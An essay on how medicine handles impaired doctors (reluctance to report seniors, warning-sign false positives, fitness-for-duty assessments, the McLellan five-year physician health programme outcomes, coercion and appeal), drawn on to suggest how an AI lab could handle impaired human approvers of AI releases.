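People are more reluctant to report colleagues who are senior to them. Geuijen and colleagues cite a study in which only 13 per cent of first-year medical students would consider reporting a senior colleague's mistake, falling to fewer than 5 per cent by the end of their training. *The opioid‐impaired provider* describes a "hidden curriculum" through which trainees absorb their seniors' attitudes, regardless of what they are formally taught. In the Dutch survey, doctors who had acted on a suspicion were on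 average four or five years older than those who had not.

Friendship can also lead people to stay silent. In the 2024 survey, 36 per cent of doctors said they might hold back because they did not want to hurt someone's career. In another survey, of more than 4,100 doctors, 32 per cent said they would definitely report a colleague working while impaired by drugs, alcohol or illness, and 56 per cent said they would do so only after talking to the colleague, according to Becker's ASC Review. A conversation may be enough if a tired approver agrees to let a deputy decide, but it can also give someone with a drinking problem time to hide it.

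But working closely together may also encourage people to act. Weenink and colleagues found that 79 per cent acted when the colleague worked in their own organisation and 50 per cent when the colleague worked elsewhere. They were also much more likely to know what to do about someone in their own organisation.

The person reported may also have reason to be afraid. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a survey of about 120 doctors, some described managers using anonymous reports and professional reviews against rivals. "Chair targets enemies," one wrote. Doctors with a grievance may have been the most likely to answer, so the survey can't show how often this happens. Still, an AI lab would need to guard against it, because someone who wanted a release approved could report that a reviewer who kept objecting was too exhausted to judge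 it.

### What a colleague can observe

Colleagues would have less reason to wait for proof if a lab asked them to report only what they had seen. An engineer could report that a manager fell asleep twice in a meeting and then approved a document the team had already replaced. The engineer can't tell, and doesn't need to know, whether the cause was a newborn baby, a sedative or a neurological illness. Nuclear workers similarly report a concern and leave the assessment to someone else.

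Lists of warning signs can mislead people who try to diagnose a colleague. In *How broad are state physician health program descriptions of physician impairment?*, Lawson and Boyd (2018) showed 199 people who worked full-time outside medicine 25 descriptions of possible impairment from the websites of US programmes for troubled doctors. Even with narrow wording, 71 per cent said at least one applied to them. Suppose 5 of a lab's 100 managers are impaired and all 5 match the list. If 71 per cent of the other 95 also match, the list flags about 72 managers, of whom 67 are fit.

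A report should therefore lead to a few questions and, if necessary, a professional assessment. StatPearls' *Fitness for Duty and Return to Work*, a medical reference article, says that a licensed clinician normally assesses the person against the demands of the job. The employer learns whether the person is fit, fit with restrictions or unfit, but not the diagnosis. The article cautions that there is little evidence on how well these assessments work and that no standard method suits every job. Before a clinician could assess someone's fitness to approve an AI release, somebody would have to define what that job requires.

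### From a referral to five years of tests

American doctors with an alcohol or drug problem often enter a physician health programme. Doctors started these programmes in the 1970s as volunteer groups to help colleagues, and the groups later became formal agencies under state licensing boards. The programmes assess and monitor doctors but leave treatment to specialist clinics. *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed 904 doctors who entered one of 16 such programmes between 1995 and 2001.

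Suppose an anaesthetist is taking opioids and her colleagues notice. They or the hospital refer her to the programme for a formal evaluation. If the evaluation confirms a problem, she signs a contract to complete treatment and, typically, five years of monitoring. As long as she keeps to the contract, the programme takes no further action against her.

Treatment usually starts in a residential clinic, where the doctors in the study stayed for an average of 72 days. Outpatient sessions follow for several months, along with meetings of a support group such as Alcoholics Anonymous. A doctor who does well can return to work under supervision about six months after starting treatment.

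She then phones the programme every working day to find out whether she must give a sample. It tests her about four times a month at first and once or twice a month later, typically for around 20 substances. Monitors also visit her workplace unannounced. After one positive result, most programmes respond with another evaluation, closer monitoring or more treatment, and some also inform the licensing board. Programmes almost always report a second positive result to the board, which can restrict, suspend or revoke her licence.

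### How the 904 doctors fared

McLellan and colleagues lost track of 102 doctors who moved out of state. Of the other 802, 631 (79 per cent) were licensed and working five years later, 42 of them outside clinical practice. Eighty-seven had lost their licences and 30 had died, six by suicide. The rest had retired or their status was unknown.

The study's most favourable figure is that 81 per cent of the 647 doctors who completed their contracts or had them extended never tested positive. This leaves out the 155 who failed to complete the programme. Of all 802 doctors, 521 (65 per cent) stayed in the programme and never tested positive. Tests once or twice a month could also have missed some lapses. If none of the 102 who moved away had kept working, the share working at five years would fall from 79 to 70 per cent. That is probably too pessimistic, because 78 of them, generally in good standing,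 had transferred to another programme.

Of 159 detected incidents of substance misuse, the records linked 10 to medical work and one to patient harm. They would not include harm that nobody noticed.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how many doctors would have recovered without a programme. McLellan and colleagues note that 40 to 60 per cent of people in ordinary addiction treatment relapse within six months of finishing it. But doctors often have more money than other patients and a career to protect, and most other patients aren't randomly tested for five years. The 16 programmes may also have been unusually well run, since the researchers chose those with good electronic records. One of the researchers worked for Alabama's programme.

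*Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme* (Brewster, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2008) found similar results in Ontario, where 71 of 100 doctors had no known relapse during monitoring. That study had no comparison group either. The two studies show that most doctors who accept treatment and close monitoring can return to work, but they don't show which part of the programme helps.

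### Coercion and the right to appeal

Few doctors enter these programmes entirely by choice. In McLellan and colleagues' study, a licensing board, hospital or other body had formally required 55 per cent of the doctors to enrol. Families, colleagues or employers had pressed the others, with an implied threat of formal action. Critics object that a doctor who disputes the diagnosis may have to choose between unnecessary treatment and losing the right to practise. Treatment cost between about $5,000 and $40,000 at the time, and doctors typically paid part of this.

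Critics also see conflicts of interest. A programme offers to help the doctor but answers to the board that can end the doctor's career, and it may have close ties to the clinics it recommends. In 2014 North Carolina's state auditor reported that the state's programme had potential conflicts of this kind and gave doctors no impartial way to dispute its assessments, but found no specific case of abuse.

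Supporters reply that the threat of losing a licence gives doctors a strong reason to finish treatment, and that the alternative is often punishment without help. McLellan and colleagues argue that if boards relied on sanctions alone, doctors would be less willing to refer one another. They add that only 26 per cent of the doctors who relapsed under monitoring tested positive again. But they concede that their evidence can't show whether the programmes are too harsh or too lenient.

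These replies support offering treatment to doctors who need it, but they don't help a doctor whom a programme has wrongly judged to be ill. That doctor needs a second opinion from someone with no stake in the first. The AMA supports the programmes and also calls for "fair, objective, and independent assessment" of possible impairment.

An AI lab might need something like a five-year programme for an executive with a lasting drinking problem, though it would not need one for an approver who had slept badly before one meeting. No licensing board could require the executive to take part, so the lab's own board would have to order an independent assessment and keep the executive away from release decisions until it was complete.
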